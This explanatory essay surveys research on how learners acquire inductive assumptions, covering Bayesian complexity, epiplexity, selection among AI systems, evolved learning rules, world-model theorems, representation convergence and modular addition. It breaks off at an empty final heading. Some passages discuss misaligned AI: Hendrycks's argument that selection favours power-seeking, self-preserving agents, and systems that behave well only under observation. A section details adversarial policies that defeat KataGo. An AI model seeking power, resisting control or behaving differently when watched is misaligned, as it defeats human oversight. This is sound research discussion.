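Shortcuts can fit the training data perfectly. Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, shows that a Bayesian learner may even favour a simple solution that fits the data less well. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply the theory to neural networks. For a solution u and n training examples, the posterior probability of the weights near u is, roughly, proportional to e⁻ᶠ, where

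F = n × ℓ(u) + λ(u) × ln n

Here ℓ(u) is the solution's average log loss per example, and λ(u) measures its complexity. A solution has a low λ if many nearby settings of the weights do almost as well. The second term has the same form as the penalty for extra parameters in a betting market, where each extra parameter added ½ ln t. The first term grows faster, so accuracy matters more as the data accumulate.

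Suppose a simple solution has a λ of 10 and an accurate one has a λ of 20, but the simple one's loss is 0.01 nats higher per example. After 1,000 examples, the simple solution has an advantage of 10 × ln 1,000 − 10, or about 59 nats, which makes it more than 10²⁵ times as probable. The two become equally probable after about 9,100 examples, and after 20,000 the accurate solution has an advantage of about 101 nats.

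Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that a network could learn a crude and dangerous substitute for the behaviour developers want, even though the training data favour the right behaviour, because the substitute is simpler, though less accurate. They note that the theorem is about Bayesian learning and that applying it to gradient descent is a hypothesis. Mingard and colleagues found a close match between Bayesian predictions and trained networks, which gives the hypothesis some support, but only for small networks and for functions that fit every training example.

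Two solutions can also have the same loss but compute their answers differently. The loss then doesn't favor the one that will behave better in new situations, so which one the network learns depends on its other biases.

### Learners with limited computing power

A network can do only a limited amount of computation for each answer. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that, like the speed prior, takes computing time into account. Among all the programs that can calculate probabilities for the data within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises

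length of the program + average log loss on the data

with both in bits. They call the length of the chosen program the data's epiplexity, which measures how much structure a learner with that time limit can extract. The remaining log loss measures how random the data still look to such a learner.

A short rule can produce data that look completely random. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell switches on or off depending on its own state and its two neighbours' states. They trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Each automaton's rule is only eight bits long, yet the models learned rule 15 almost immediately and made no progress on rule 30. They kept improving slowly on rule 54 as training continued, and that rule had the highest epiplexity. The three rules are about equally simple when measured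 by program length, but only rule 15 is simple for a learner with limited time.

The best theory for a limited learner can also be longer than the process that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. The author can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the name must work backwards from the clues. In one experiment, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table giving the chance that each symbol follows another. A network that saw only part of the table before predicting the sequence learned to use that part and to estimate the missing chances by counting earlier symbols, a method the generating program did not contain. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when the network saw all or none of it.

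Two learners with different amounts of computing power can therefore learn different things from the same data. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games that gave the final position first and then the moves leading to it. With enough computing power, the networks extracted more structure from these records than from records that gave the moves first, probably because they had to represent the board in more depth. The order made no difference for networks with little computing power, which probably learned only surface statistics.

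The objects into which a learner divides the world may also depend on its computing power. In the Game of Life, a learner with unlimited computing power can simulate every cell and needs no other concepts. A limited learner does better by recognising shapes that recur and move predictably, and by learning how each kind behaves. This fits Minsky's argument that limited minds need recurring objects, but a learner that can simulate more of the underlying process has less need of the objects people use.

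## What does competition among AI systems select for?

Several processes that shape AI select among learners, including gradient descent, the engineering choices that led to today's activation functions, and the market for finished products. All of them reward good results on the cases that come up. They favour human assumptions only where those cases require them or the people choosing want them.

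### Layers of selection

| Layer | What varies | What the score measures | How directly it tests inductive assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | The weights of one network | Loss on training examples | Hardly at all, since rules that fit the examples equally well score the same |
| Research | Architectures and learning algorithms | Results on new examples, usually from a benchmark | Fairly directly, but only for the kinds of case in the benchmark |
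| The market | Finished products | Usefulness, price, speed and reputation | Indirectly, through the mistakes that customers notice |

Gradient descent cannot separate "green" from "grue" if every emerald in the training data predates the change of colour in the definition of "grue". Which one the network learns depends on its design and starting weights. Researchers compare designs on examples that the networks have not seen, so a design with unsuitable assumptions does badly. But these examples usually come from the same source as the training data, so they would also predate the change.

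Buyers use AI products on new cases, including some that no benchmark contains, but they judge each product as a whole. A customer who prefers one translation program to another can't tell whether the preferred program has better assumptions or just more data. Customers may also reward answers that look right to them, which favours products that match human expectations even when those expectations are wrong. Training puts a similar pressure on language models by rewarding them for predicting what people write.

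### Is gradient descent a kind of natural selection?

Gradient descent works on a single network, so at first sight it has no population in which anything could spread. Raab, de Alfaro and Liu (2022), in *Conjugate Natural Selection*, connect it to evolution by considering a whole distribution of hypotheses. If ρ(h) is the share of hypothesis h, L(h) is its loss and L̄ is the average loss, the replicator equation in continuous time is

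rate of change of ρ(h) = ρ(h) × (L̄ − L(h))

For example, if three hypotheses have equal shares and losses of 1, 2 and 3, the average loss is 2. The share of the best hypothesis grows at a rate of 1/3, the share of the worst shrinks at the same rate, and the share of the middle one doesn't change.

Ordinary gradient descent does something different, even with only two hypotheses. Let p be the share of hypothesis A and 1 − p the share of B. The average loss is p × L(A) + (1 − p) × L(B), and its slope with respect to p is L(A) − L(B). Moving p down this slope gives

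gradient descent: rate of change of p = L(B) − L(A)

replicator equation: rate of change of p = p(1 − p) × (L(B) − L(A))

If A's loss is lower by 1, gradient descent raises A's share, p, at a rate of 1 however rare A is. Under selection, the rate is 0.25 when A makes up half the population and about 0.01 when it makes up one per cent, because a rare type has few members to multiply. Natural gradient descent, a variant of gradient descent, measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution rather than p. In this example, it multiplies the slope by p(1 − p), which gives exactly the replicator equation.

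No computer can store a separate population share for every possible setting of a large network's weights, so a practical method has to describe the population with a few numbers, such as the centre and spread of a bell curve. Selection may push the population towards a shape that no bell curve has. Raab and colleagues prove that, under this restriction, natural gradient descent follows the replicator equation as closely, in the least-squares sense, as the chosen family of distributions allows. They compare the choice of a measure of distance to a journey from Rome to Chicago, which lie at nearly the same latitude. The shortest route on a flat map runs almost due west, but the shortest route over the globe starts north-west.

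The theorem supports treating some kinds of training as selection, but developers usually train one network at a time, with methods closer to ordinary gradient descent. Variation also enters differently. A bell curve gives every hypothesis some probability, so no hypothesis can die out permanently the way a type can under the replicator equation. Gradient descent on a single network calculates which small change would reduce the loss fastest, so it doesn't depend on a favorable mutation arising by chance.

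### Evolution, domestication or upbringing?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will shape AI agents and tend to make them selfish. Boudry and Friederich reconstruct his argument in *The Selfish Machine?* before criticising it. The argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some variants reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks thinks AI systems in a competitive economy will meet all three, since there are many systems, some succeed more than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, and altruism evolves only under special conditions, such as among relatives. Hendrycks expects those conditions to be missing once AI systems surpass people, so he expects the systems that spread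 to be the ones that seek power and preserve themselves.

Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are so minimal that a process can meet them and still differ greatly from evolution in the wild. In typical natural selection, small undirected changes pass from parents to offspring. AI companies borrow ideas from their rivals, so lines of descent mix, and they sometimes replace a design wholesale. Above all, engineers have some idea in advance of what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which breeders choose animals for traits such as docility, so animals can compete intensely to be bred without becoming aggressive. They argue that a market can be ruthless without selecting blindly. But they accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

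Domestication is the better description as long as people decide which systems to copy. But their choices protect them only from traits they can recognise. A buyer who cannot tell a docile system from one that behaves well only under observation will select both. Competition may also make it harder for developers to insist on a safer product if it is slower or more expensive.

This dispute is about motives, and a selfish agent and a docile one could make the same predictions. The engineers' foresight affects inductive assumptions in another way, because engineers mostly try ideas they can think of and understand. Human ideas are therefore common among the variants before any competition begins. If AI systems turn out to learn by methods that people would recognise, this may be partly because people proposed those methods.

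Another objection to the evolutionary analogy is that the two processes change different things. Evolution changes genes, which specify how a person learns from experience. Gradient descent changes the network's own connections, so it resembles one person's upbringing more than the history of a species. Evolution selected for spreading genes, yet people don't set out to spread theirs as widely as possible. On this view, that mismatch is weak evidence about AI training. No early human had the concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour those who valued it.

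This is a good reason not to infer what a network will learn from what evolution did to people. It applies less to architectures and learning algorithms, which correspond roughly to the genome. Researchers choose them by how well the resulting networks learn, much as selection acted on the fruit flies that differed in whether they learned more readily from smell or colour.

### Machines that search for learning rules

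One way to reduce the influence of human ideas is to let a machine propose the variants. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) evolved whole learning algorithms from 65 mathematical operations typically learned by the end of high school. Each algorithm was a short program in three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from the correct answers. The programs started empty. In every cycle, the search removed the oldest program, picked a few others at random, copied the best of them and changed the copy at random, for instance by inserting an instruction. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in ten million did better than a standard method.

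In one experiment, an evolutionary search looked for programs that could learn to match the outputs of neural networks with random weights. When the search used a single such task, it evolved a program with that network's weights written into it. When it used 100 tasks with different weights, a program had to find the weights for each task, and the search evolved one that used backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how much each weight contributed to an error. The researchers had allowed only operations that small neural networks need, which made this discovery easier.

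They then allowed many more operations and had the programs tell apart pairs of classes from a set of small photographs. The best evolved program got 84.1 per cent of new images right, compared with 82.2 per cent for a small hand-designed network. It added noise to its inputs, multiplied signals together, rescaled its updates to a fixed length and summed its weights during training. Researchers already knew versions of all four techniques.

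Real and colleagues also started the search from a working network and varied the conditions.

| Condition | What the search tended to add | Runs in which it appeared | Comparison runs in which it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 80 training examples | Random noise inside the network | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Only 10 passes through the data | Steps that get smaller as training goes on | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
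| Ten classes of image | A step size calculated from the average weight | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Engineers use versions of the first two methods for the same purposes. The third is unfamiliar, and Real and colleagues do not know why it helps.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts and receives rewards, gives a similar mixture. Most human-designed methods estimate the value of each situation, meaning the total reward that will follow from it. In temporal-difference learning, the agent moves each estimate towards the reward it receives next plus its estimate for the next situation. For example, if it values a situation at 5, then receives a reward of 1 and reaches a situation it values at 6, it raises the 5 towards 7. Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, report that their search rediscovered this method from scratch on simple tasks.

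*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) left more of the learning rule open to search. Its rule was a neural network that determined how agents changed both their behaviour and 30 extra numbers with no assigned meaning. After training, those numbers carried information about future rewards, and the rule updated them from one another much as temporal-difference learning does. The researchers could recover ordinary values from them almost as accurately as from the standard method. The search had found something close to the human concept of value, but it contained more information, because the researchers could also recover values that give less weight to distant rewards, which a single standard estimate does not contain.

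The same approach on a larger scale produced DiscoRL, a rule that Google DeepMind published in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*). A large population of agents, each learning in its own environment, shared one rule-making network that began with random weights. The researchers adjusted the network in the direction that would have improved the agents' performance. A version developed on 57 Atari video games also worked well on games not used in its development, and DiscoRL outperformed many human-designed rules. Some of its predictions had meanings new to researchers. These predictions identified features of events a moderate time ahead, such as an approaching large reward or how unpredictable the agent's own future choices would be.

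The searches repeatedly returned to predicting future reward and to learning from later predictions, which suggests that these ideas are useful to many learners and not only to people. But human choices shaped what the searches could find. Real and colleagues acknowledge that their programs handled one example at a time, which ruled out methods that compare examples within a batch. DeepMind's agents had a policy and a set of predictions because its researchers gave them that structure.

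More recent searches use language models to write the variants. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) reports complete learning rules that, after some tuning, are competitive with existing ones on several standard tasks. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) finds that some structures recur across independent searches, including training targets that depend on how far the agent has progressed. This recurrence is weaker evidence of a universal solution than the discoveries from scratch, because the language models were editing human algorithms and had learned from human writing.

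### Learning whatever the tasks have in common

A learner that trains on many tasks comes to make assumptions that fit those tasks, whether or not people would make them. Suppose training presents one urn after another. The learner sees some draws from each, predicts the next, and pays log loss. Among the urns whose first three draws are red, let f be the fraction whose fourth is also red. If the learner gives red a probability of p after three reds, its average loss in these cases is

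−f ln p − (1 − f) ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p equals f. The same holds for every other sequence of draws that occurs in training, so the best possible learner makes the same predictions as a Bayesian whose prior is the distribution of urns. It can do this without carrying out Bayes' rule.

| Urns in training | Best probability of red after three reds |
|---|---|
| Each has its own fixed chance of red, all values being equally common | 4/5 |
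| Every draw is a fair coin toss | 1/2 |
| Each starts with 5 red and 5 white balls, with no replacement | 2/7 |
| Each is a Friedman urn, which gains a ball of the opposite colour after each draw | 1/5 |

The bottom row is the inverted rule, so training on Friedman's urns would produce a capable anti-inductive learner. Laplace's learner would do worse there, losing an extra 1.2 bits on average each time it predicted after three reds. The expectation that patterns continue comes from training tasks in which they do, not from the training procedure itself.

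The argument assumes that the learner is flexible enough, is trained on enough tasks and reaches the lowest loss. When there are few tasks, a learner can do just as well by memorising them, as the AutoML-Zero program with built-in weights did. The rule that Oh and colleagues found in 2020 was also partly specialised. It beat a standard human-designed algorithm on most of the simple environments used in training. On Atari games, which were not used in training, it surpassed human scores in 14 but was weaker overall than the standard algorithm. Its Atari results improved as the researchers added more kinds of training environment, and DiscoRL also improved when its training environments were more numerous, varied and complex. Assumptions that suit only a few tasks help less when the range of tasks is broader.

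Competition, like other kinds of selection, doesn't constrain how a system handles cases that never arise. If no urn in training began with three reds, any value of p would score equally well.

### The blind spot in Go programs

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups of them by surrounding them. The strongest programs learn by self-play, playing against themselves and adjusting their networks to favour moves that lead to wins. This is intense competition, and idealised versions of it provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested how close real programs come to that ideal. It attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, by training an adversary that played only against a fixed copy of KataGo and could consult that copy's network.

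Their first adversary exploited the rules for ending a game by getting KataGo to pass too early. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. After the researchers blocked that method, a new adversary learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounded and captured. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. The ring strategy won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Training the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

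The adversary could beat KataGo but lost to amateurs, who had no chance against KataGo in normal play. The three formed a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had expected such cycles to become rare among very skilled players. Human experts also learned the ring strategy and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developers had already adopted the first, starting at most a few tenths of a per cent of its self-play games from positions with dangerous rings. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for weaknesses and KataGo then trained against it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly.

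| Defended program | New adversary's method | Adversary's win rate | Positions the program examined per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Induces it to give away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Elongated ring, with many of the adversary's stones open to capture | 81% | 512 |

The defences stopped KataGo from losing to the original adversary, and the program that had been through nine rounds beat all the adversaries it had trained against. But none of the defences withstood a newly trained adversary. The adversaries in the table that won 91 and 81 per cent of their games were trained with only about a twentieth of the computation used for the defended program. The vision transformer also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues think a robust Go program may be possible but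 will probably require significant changes in design. The May 2024 network, the newest they attacked, was harder to beat than the original, so the extra training had at least reduced the weakness.

Because networks of two very different designs had the same flaw, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against a copy of itself meets the positions that two such players would reach. If neither player tries to surround a ring, misjudging rings rarely loses a game, so there is almost no selection pressure against it. Self-play can run for millions of games without correcting the flaw, because the positions that expose it hardly ever occur. An opponent that plays differently can supply that pressure, as the adversaries did.

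Lack of exposure cannot be the whole explanation, however. After training on many rings, the programs still failed on new ones that differed in size, position or the stones inside. Human players find these differences minor and can defend against one ring about as easily as another. So even when competition exposed the programs to the dangerous positions, they generalised more narrowly than people do. They had evidently learned to handle particular kinds of ring, whereas an amateur would learn one idea that covers them all.

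## Do separately trained systems build the same model of the world?

Two recent theorems show that an agent cannot do well at a wide enough range of tasks without accurate information about how its environment works. Capable agents in the same environment must therefore share much of that information, though they can store it differently and make different predictions about cases their tasks never test. A win rate doesn't show everything a system has learned about its environment, since two Go programs can win equally often even if only one can defend a ring of stones.

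### What a competent agent must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent in an environment with a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. From a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. In the theorem, "world model" refers to these probabilities. Each goal the agent receives is a sequence of steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of a perfect agent on goals up to a depth n. If δ is 0.1, the agent achieves each of these goals with at least 90 per cent of the highest possible probability.

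Anyone who can set goals for such an agent and watch what it does can work out the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, and at most 0.007 at depth 10,001.

In the proof, an observer infers the agent's probabilities from its choices between goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability 0.7. The robot has to choose between two goals, that the door opens at most r times in ten pushes or that it opens more than r times. When r is 6, "more than 6" has a probability of 0.65, so a perfect agent chooses it. When r is 7, "at most 7" has a probability of 0.62, so the agent switches. From the switch at 7, an observer can conclude that the door opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, the range narrows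 to about one percentage point. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

Agents that optimize only for the next step don't need to learn how likely each outcome is. To open the door on the next attempt, a robot has to rank pushing above pulling, but it doesn't need to estimate how often either works. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on such goals places no limit on the value of any single probability.

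They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about failure rates. A simplified version of their method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) also deals with agents that succeed at some goals and fail at others, and seeks guarantees for each transition separately. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot fully observe their environment.

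*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves an earlier theorem in which the environment changes instead of the goal. It applies to agents whose decisions don't affect their surroundings, such as a doctor judging which patients are at risk. The doctor might move to a ward where every patient has received a drug that cures some diseases and has side effects. To keep judging well without retraining, the doctor must know how the drug affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. The theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has happened and chooses well after any of a large set of such changes. In almost all tasks of this kind, a perfect agent's decisions determine the complete causal model of everything that influences the outcome, including things the agent never observes. For an agent that falls slightly short, the error in the model grows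 in proportion to the shortfall.

The good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite for the same conclusion, gives it little support. A controller that does the same thing in every state can satisfy the theorem, and such a controller hardly has a model of anything.

### What the theorems leave open

An agent could keep its world model as a table of probabilities, as a simulation, or as a large collection of habits from which an observer could calculate the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour encodes the model, but they note that they don't prove the agent plans with it. The observer also supplies the list of states, so the result doesn't determine which concepts the agent uses.

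The agent can misjudge rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, so the agent might treat the event as impossible or as several times likelier than it is. The causal theorem covers only factors that influence the outcome, and it may not cover those that change how much the results vary but not their average.

An agent can also achieve every goal in one fixed environment without knowing what causes what. If two lamps always light together, the agent can predict both even if it doesn't know whether one switches on the other. That knowledge would improve its predictions only if someone disconnected one of the lamps.

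Both theorems rely on a wide variety of tasks, whereas the "Fitness Beats Truth" theorem uses a single fixed payoff. They also assume that the agent is competent at all of these tasks, but selection can test only past performance.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers can also compare trained networks by their representations. A representation is the internal activity by which a network encodes an input, written as a list of numbers. These lists can differ in length between networks, so researchers usually compare which inputs each network treats as similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs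 and sentences are different shadows of the same world.

Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision network represented most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption. The score is the average share of the ten that match, and chance gives about 0.01. Better language models agreed more with vision networks, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between that and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision networks with one another. The networks that did well on a range of visual tasks were more alike in how they represented pictures than the networks that did badly.

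Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures that may lead separately trained networks to represent the world in similar ways. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks can get closer to the best representation, and a preference for simple solutions narrows the choice further. That preference can make networks alike only if they share a measure of simplicity, which current networks partly do because engineers build them from the same components. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the available hardware and researchers' preference for human-like systems may also produce convergence. They don't expect convergence in systems built for one narrow purpose.

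A mathematical model explains how pictures and words could lead to the same representation. Some networks learn by distinguishing observations that occur close together from observations that someone has paired at random. After ideal training, the similarity between the representations of two observations a and b is, up to a constant,

log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

For example, if cows appear in 10 per cent of scenes, grass in 20 per cent, and both in 8 per cent, they occur together four times as often as they would by chance, so their similarity is log 4. If each event in the world has exactly one picture and one caption, these frequencies are the same in pictures and captions. A network trained only on pictures and one trained only on captions will then learn the same similarities.

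Real pictures and captions don't correspond so neatly. No photograph can show that somebody believes in freedom of speech, and a caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph. In keeping with the model, Huh and colleagues found more agreement when the captions were more detailed. The model also predicts agreement only between learners with similar experience, because learners who encounter the same things in different proportions will learn different similarities.

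### How much do the representations agree?

Larger networks can appear more similar even if they have nothing in common. They represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which raises some similarity scores by chance. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, which gives larger networks more chances of a lucky match. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) measured these effects by shuffling captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, then corrected the real scores using the scores from the shuffled data. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, it calculated how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's ability.

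| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with ability, before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities among all the items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The overall shape of the two sets of representations | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which ten items are closest | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that different networks increasingly represent the same things as neighbours, but are not converging on how far apart those things are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

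Other researchers dispute where the agreement stops. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared models by the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one tree. More capable models shared more of these links, which suggests that they agree on more than local neighbourhoods. When the lengths of the links also had to match, agreement fell and the trend with capability flattened. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88 per cent of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little to the neighbour test.

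Shi and colleagues also question the correction for chance, showing that it can itself remove a trend when applied to the best match among all layers. In one family of language models, it changed a correlation of 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the CKA scores of language models kept their original trend with size. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall arrangement of representations is converging.

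The measured agreement between vision and language networks also depends on the size of the collection. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the neighbour test with up to 15 million items to choose from. The score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the lower score means about one shared neighbour for every twelve pictures. In a small collection, both networks may match a car with another car because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision network can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models kept agreeing as the collection grew.

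When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten items, agreement between picture and text networks stayed steady. They conclude that the networks share broad categories but organise the details differently. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in agreement under the nearest-ten measure to its finer scale of comparison. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion, since two networks can agree at a coarse scale and disagree at a fine one.

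Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that models with random weights had more similar representations than trained ones, so shared design must account for much of that similarity. Among trained models, the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, and it was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. The models appeared to take in problems similarly but then process them differently.

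*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises a philosophical objection, arguing that correlations between representations cannot determine what those representations are about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. For example, an internal signal that responds to horses, and also to cows on dark nights, might mean "horse" or "horse or dimly lit cow". Goodman's emeralds illustrate a similar difficulty in inferring shared assumptions from shared representations. A green learner and a grue learner could represent every emerald seen so far identically, and so get a perfect score on all these tests.

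### Natural abstractions

The AI researcher John Wentworth has proposed a different reason to expect shared concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the structure of the world makes certain summaries useful to almost any learner, so many kinds of mind will come to use the same ones. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives a mathematical version, in which a "latent" is a variable that a learner uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly.

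Suppose someone flips a bent coin in two batches of 1,000. Once they know the coin's chance of heads, the first batch is no further help in predicting the second. Either batch alone is also enough to estimate that chance, usually to within three percentage points. The chance of heads is therefore a natural latent, which is a variable that accounts for everything the parts of the data have in common and that a learner can recover even if some part is missing.

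Together, the two properties force agreement. Suppose two agents give the same probabilities to the flips but explain them with different latents, V and W. If V can be worked out exactly from either batch, and the batches are independent given W, then W must determine V. Otherwise, someone who knew W could learn more about V from the first batch and use it to predict the second, so the batches would not be independent given W. If W can also be worked out exactly from either batch, and the batches are also independent given V, then V determines W by the same argument, and the agents have the same concept under two names. For a real coin this is only approximately true, because the estimates contain errors.

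*Natural Latents* gives two reasons why capable systems might use such variables. A system that can pass only a little information from one part to another needs the smallest summary that still supports its predictions. A system that must cope with missing or faulty inputs will rely on information that many inputs contain. Brains and computers share these limits, as in Minsky's argument about aliens. But the proof assumes that agents already agree about the observations, so it cannot show that learners with different assumptions will come to agree. It also applies only where natural latents exist, and some things that minds think about may not have any.

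### Translation without a dictionary

If two models arrange texts in nearly the same pattern, we should be able to match the patterns without knowing which text is which, as someone could align two unlabelled star maps by the shapes of the constellations. Jha, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), using embeddings, the lists of numbers a model produces for whole passages of text. They gave their program, vec2vec, a million embeddings from each of two models. Each model's embeddings came from different passages, so no embedding had a known partner in the other set.

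The program learned to translate both kinds of embedding into and out of a shared form. Its training favoured translations that another network couldn't distinguish from genuine embeddings, that reproduced the original embedding when translated back, and that preserved the similarities between passages. Jha and colleagues tested the program by translating an embedding and checking whether the closest of 8,192 genuine embeddings belonged to the same passage.

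| Translation | Correct match, text like the training data | Correct match, medical records |
|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 60% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% |
| CLIP to Granite | 72% | Not reported |
| GTE to CLIP | 0% | Not reported |

The 99 per cent result for Granite and GTR is striking because the models have different underlying architectures and their embeddings never matched before translation. The perfect score for GTE and Stella means less, because both build on the same earlier model, BERT, and their embeddings already matched without translation. The weakest results in the table involve medical records, which were unlike the training text, and CLIP, which learned partly from images. The method also needed a lot of data, and accuracy fell to about 1 per cent with only 10,000 embeddings from one of the models. Because training was unstable, Jha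 and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

Text models therefore share more structure with one another than with models that learn from images, as Koepke and colleagues also found. This is easy to explain if much of the agreement comes from the data, because the text models all learned from human writing. A learner with different senses or a different history might not fit the same pattern.

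### Two ways to add

Networks can reach the same right answer in different ways. One example is modular addition, the arithmetic of a 12-hour clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms that small networks use for it. In both, the network places the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face, where 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees.

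The "clock" algorithm adds the angles by multiplying the coordinates of the two points. For 5 and 9, the total is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies in the direction of 210 degrees, and doubling this also gives 420. But the midpoint is half as far from the centre as the original points. For opposite numbers such as 9 and 3, it is at the centre and has no direction. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different spacings.

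*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the score that each algorithm assigns to a possible answer c to the sum a + b:

clock: cos(k(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

The angle between neighbouring numbers is k, which is 30 degrees on a clock face. Both scores are highest for the correct answer, but the pizza score also depends on how far apart a and b are. When a is 9 and b is 5, the pizza score is half the clock score. Two networks can therefore give the same answers with different patterns of confidence, and someone who saw only the answers could not tell which algorithm each network used.

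A network's design influences which algorithm it learns. The clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs together, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU layers compute easily. Small transformers used the pizza algorithm when researchers kept their attention weights the same for every input.

According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By the exact theorem, the remainders after division by 5 and by 7 identify any whole number from 0 to 34. For example, 23 is the only number in that range that leaves remainders of 3 and 2. In the networks, a group of neurons responds to numbers at regular intervals. In one pizza network that added numbers modulo 59, a neuron that responded strongly to some number also responded strongly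 to the numbers four higher and four lower. Each group narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and the groups together pick out one.

The networks' algorithms are the same only at an abstract level of description, which is enough to predict their answers but not their confidence. Modular addition is also an unusually favourable case for convergence because it has an exact mathematical structure that a network can exploit, whereas most of what people and animals learn is less exactly structured.

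### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

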